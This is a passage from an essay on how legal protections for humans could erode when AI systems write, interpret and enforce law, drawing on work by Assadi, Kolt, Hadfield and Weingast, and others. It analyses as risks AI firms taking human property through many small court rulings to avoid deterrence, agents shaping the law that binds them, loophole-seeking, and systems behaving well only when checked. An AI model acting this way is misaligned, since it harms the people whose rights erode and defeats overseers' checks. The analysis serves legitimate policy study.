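Assadi wrote mainly about violent or total seizure. When Filan asked about partial seizure, Assadi agreed that it can be economically rational and gave Thomas Jefferson's policy toward Native Americans as an example. Jefferson wanted tribes to give up hunting for modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and then to hand over most of the rest in what Assadi called a "semi-coerced sale". The tribes would have had secure title to the land they kept, but someone else would have decided how much they needed. Assadi does not call this just, but he thinks it would have worked if Andrew Jackson had not broken the treaties.

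An example with invented figures shows how slow change could avoid causing alarm. Suppose an AI-run company with $10 billion in property could gain $100 million by openly seizing human land. If the seizure raised the company's chance of later losing all its property by two percentage points, the expected cost would be $200 million, and the company would be better off leaving the land alone. But suppose it could take the same $100 million from the human owners through twenty court rulings on land values, each worth $5 million. If each ruling raised that chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected cost of all twenty would be $20 million, less than the gain.

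AI owners might stop such a company. They could read every ruling and have old cases decided again, and they would have good reason to pay for this if their own wealth depended on the results. A rule that let majority shareholders issue themselves cheap stock would hurt an obsolete AI system living on its dividends as much as it hurt a human retiree. The AI system's objections would therefore protect the retiree too, probably better than she could protect herself.

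But a ruling that shortened a family's notice period would give the same AI shareholder no reason to worry about its own safety, just as people do not fear for their homes when a court narrows somebody else's fishing rights. So Assadi's deterrent seems to apply to slow reinterpretation only where AI owners rely on the same rule in the same way as humans.

Filan raised the related worry that one violation could set off others. If each of 100 AI systems had a 0.5 percent chance of robbing humans, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 39 percent, and the rest would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought AI systems might police one another to keep the property system intact. Such policing would be difficult if the substance of the law drifted, because a company that took human property by winning in court would appear to have acted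 legally.

AI systems would also have motives for changing the law. Kolt warns that an agent with influence over the rules that apply to it can "write its own law". Kolt adds that the pressure could come from humans, for example if an AI company directs its agents to enforce some laws and ignore others for commercial reasons. Hanson wrote in 2009 that the natives of a democracy might similarly worry about immigrants voting to overturn the law under which they prospered. AI systems that write court judgments could change the law without a vote.

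Developers could train AI systems to care about humans, and Assadi expects this to be fairly easy at first. But he expects their values to drift as later systems replace earlier ones, and he wants property rights to protect people once that happens. By then, however, the systems applying property law would have less reason to interpret it in humans' favor.

### When enforcement no longer needs humans

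*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) explains how law can work without police, as it largely did in medieval Iceland and in California during the gold rush. In its model, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and can profit by cheating either one. In an invented example, cheating earns the seller $10, and each buyer who then stays away for one period costs it $6. If only the cheated buyer stays away, the seller is still $4 ahead. If both stay away, it loses $2, so it has no reason to cheat.

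The buyers have different private ideas of what counts as cheating and no way to consult each other. They need a public institution, such as a court, to classify the seller's conduct so that both know when to boycott. The buyer who was not cheated must also be willing to give up a period of trade. It accepts this loss to keep the system going, because it expects the same court to protect it later. The court's rules therefore have to serve everyone who must join the boycott for it to work.

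Drift would interfere with this early. If the court gradually changes what it classifies as wrongful, the buyers never receive the signal to boycott. They might object if the change hurt them, but otherwise they would have no reason to notice it.

Hadfield and Weingast do not consider someone whose help is unnecessary, but their model can easily include her. Suppose the two buyers are AI-run firms and a human also buys from the seller, in amounts too small to matter much to it. If the seller delivers less than she paid for, the firms have a reason to punish it, since they could be next. But suppose the court gives customers until the next morning to inspect a delivery, and the firms finish inspecting within minutes. If the court cuts the time to an hour, the human loses a protection, but the firms are unaffected and go on enforcing the court's decisions.

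Human participation is currently a large part of how law is enforced. Hadfield and Weingast argue that law needs the support of ordinary citizens, and that the rule of law probably cannot survive if only a state agency enforces it. A review in Jotwell quotes their conclusion that private enforcement must have "an essential role". If AI systems took over most buying, policing and litigation, enforcement could still be widely shared, but among AI systems rather than people.

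The law already protects some people who do nothing to enforce it. Infants cannot boycott anyone, but they have legal protection, partly because adults love them and were once infants themselves. Zanarone and Aldashev model another way the weak could be protected in societies where only the powerful can punish. The weak and the powerful both pay taxes to a ruler, who uses the money to reward the powerful for punishing other powerful people who break the law. Only humans with property could pay for this protection, and it would weaken if drift reduced what their property was worth.

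*The logic of commitment*, a book chapter on the rule of law, gives a stronger reason for hope. It argues that when people ignore laws they find inconvenient, they become less able to rely on one another to uphold the laws they want. AI systems might therefore keep enforcing a month's notice for tenants because they valued the legal system as a whole. However, the chapter applies this argument to groups that enforce laws against their own interests, so it could also explain why humans would keep supporting a system that had turned against them. The argument is also about abandoning law. If a tribunal slowly redefined "reasonable notice", neither the tribunal nor the AI landlords who obeyed its decisions would have abandoned the law.

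### Protections that AI systems also use

None of these writers sorts legal protections by whether AI systems would need them too, but their arguments suggest that this distinction matters a great deal. AI systems that trade need enforceable contracts and secure title, so they have reason to notice if either decays, but they do not need limits on working hours, safety from bodily injury or a state pension. This suggests that protections only humans use are more exposed to adverse drift, because the shared-law argument gives AI systems no reason of their own to maintain them.

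| Protection | Use to AI systems | How it could weaken while its wording stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable contracts | High | Courts stop excusing human mistakes and delays |
| Secure title | High | Taxes or fees rise beyond what a human owner can pay |
| Fair treatment of small shareholders | High for older systems living on investments | Courts accept low prices for new shares |
| Reasonable notice for tenants | Low | Customary notice falls to what a server tenant needs |
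| Limits on working hours | None | More jobs fall under an exemption |
| Bodily safety | Low, since property law covers hardware | Courts require fewer precautions |
| State pensions | None | Payments fall behind the cost of living |

The law could come to protect people from injury less, even if the legal test stays the same and nobody decides that human bodies matter less. American courts often judge carelessness by a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which requires people to take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose a $10,000 guardrail in a factory would prevent a 1 percent chance of an injury. If the injury would cost the victim $2 million, including $1.7 million in lost earnings, the expected harm is $20,000 and the factory has to install the rail. If humans no longer earn wages, the loss is $300,000,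 the expected harm is $3,000, and the factory can leave the rail out.

Courts could prevent this by putting a higher value on pain or on life itself, as some already do for retired victims. Criminal law would still forbid deliberate violence. But a judge would have to choose to raise those values, and the firms paying for guardrails would argue against it.

Drift in standards of care could also harm people accused of carelessness. Kolt worries that AI systems might produce laws that people cannot obey, for example by requiring precautions against an enormous number of risks. A change in how courts interpret "reasonable" care would be enough to do this, even if the wording of the law stayed the same. If most drivers are AI systems that brake within milliseconds, a court could come to treat a person with normal human reaction time as negligent.

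AI rights could weaken rules on working hours, though this would matter mainly while people still had jobs. American regulations deny overtime pay to certain salaried managers, and one of several conditions is that the manager regularly directs at least two other employees. An office worker who supervises ten AI agents does not meet that condition today. If the law came to treat the agents as employees with wages, she might meet it without anyone amending the regulation.

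A retiree who owns shares through a pension fund relies on property and contract law, which AI investors also need. A retiree who lives on a state pension relies instead on a government promise to pay benefits that only humans can collect. AI systems would have less reason to maintain protections like this one, and people with little property rely on them most.

Salib and Goldstein's argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* supports the same inference, although it concerns rights for AI. They reject a plan to protect AI systems only through basic negative rights, such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily. Those rights help one side roughly as much as they hurt the other, so humans could not credibly promise to keep honoring them. If AI systems became the stronger side, they likewise could not credibly promise to honor a human tenant's right to a month's notice, which costs an AI landlord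 rent and gives it nothing in return.

Contract law could be perfectly secure and still hurt people like a tenant who pays her rent a day late. The more AI systems valued reliable contracts, the less willing they might be to allow the excuses and extensions that human judges have granted.

Legal protections that only humans need could survive. Voters can defend them for as long as elections decide who makes the law. Precise wording also helps. AI systems would gain little as homeowners from California's 2 percent cap on annual increases in a property's assessed value, but the cap leaves courts almost nothing to reinterpret. The weakest protections are probably those that only humans need and that rest on a vague word like "reasonable".

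### AI designed to follow the law and its purpose

If AI systems had no reason of their own to maintain these protections, developers could try to give them one. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* places this proposal in a wider field that also studies how legal methods of interpretation could guide an AI system's decisions. The paper describes following the law as a "lower bound" on good behavior, to be combined with other safeguards.

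A commenter on Hanson's essay asked why, if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they should not give them other values as well. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* offers a partial answer. Companies currently choose the values, often with little public input, whereas in a democracy people can take part in making the law. But a system that applies the law still needs values. To decide how much notice is reasonable, it must weigh a tenant's home against a landlord's income, and the statute does not specify how much weight to give each. This makes Hanson's advice to prefer law to values much harder to follow when the robots are also the judges.

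Developers would have to decide whether the system should follow a law's wording or its purpose. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI system all the world's laws and financial data and telling it to seek "maximum profit legally". Schneier expected it to find loopholes that people might never notice. Kolt suggests that a system might respect the spirit of a law if it treated the law as a standard for its own conduct, as Hart's officials do. Nobody has a reliable way to tell such a system from one that behaves well only when it expects to be checked.

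In the invented lease, a landlord's agent that followed the wording and the latest ruling would lawfully give the family an hour to leave. If it followed the purpose of the notice requirement instead, it would give them time to find another home. If the tribunal's system had also followed that purpose, the notice period might never have fallen below a month. However, in Katz and Zamir's experiments, models told to decide according to justice disregarded the legal rules, so an instruction to follow purpose might produce decisions that nobody could predict from the statute.

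Judges find a law's purpose in preambles, committee reports and earlier decisions, and AI systems may come to write all of these. Kolt sees this circularity in legal alignment, where law is supposed to steer AI systems that are themselves producing the law. If a hundred recent judgments described the purpose of a housing act as an efficient rental market, an agent could faithfully follow that purpose even though the legislature had passed the act to protect tenants.

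Kolt discusses using AI systems to check whether other AI systems obey the law, which would help only if the checkers did not misread the law in the same way. Governments could also require the documents that guide AI models to put obedience to law first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that such documents could in principle have to start with a "special section that takes precedence". When Kolt was writing, obeying the law was not among the hard constraints in Claude's constitution. Even if it were, the constraint would refer to whatever the law had come to mean.

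A legislature could weaken the circularity by stating the statute's purpose in terms of human needs. A housing act might define reasonable notice as long enough for a typical household to find another home and move, and state that no court decision may override this definition. The notice period could then shorten if moving became easier for families, but not because servers can relocate in minutes. This makes a vague standard more like a rule, and current models apply rules well.

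Legislators would have to do the same for thousands of other protections, and to guess which human needs their successors would overlook. They would also entrench their own prejudices. The delegates who wrote Louisiana's 1898 constitution clearly meant to keep Black citizens from voting, and an AI system that followed their purpose faithfully would have done so.
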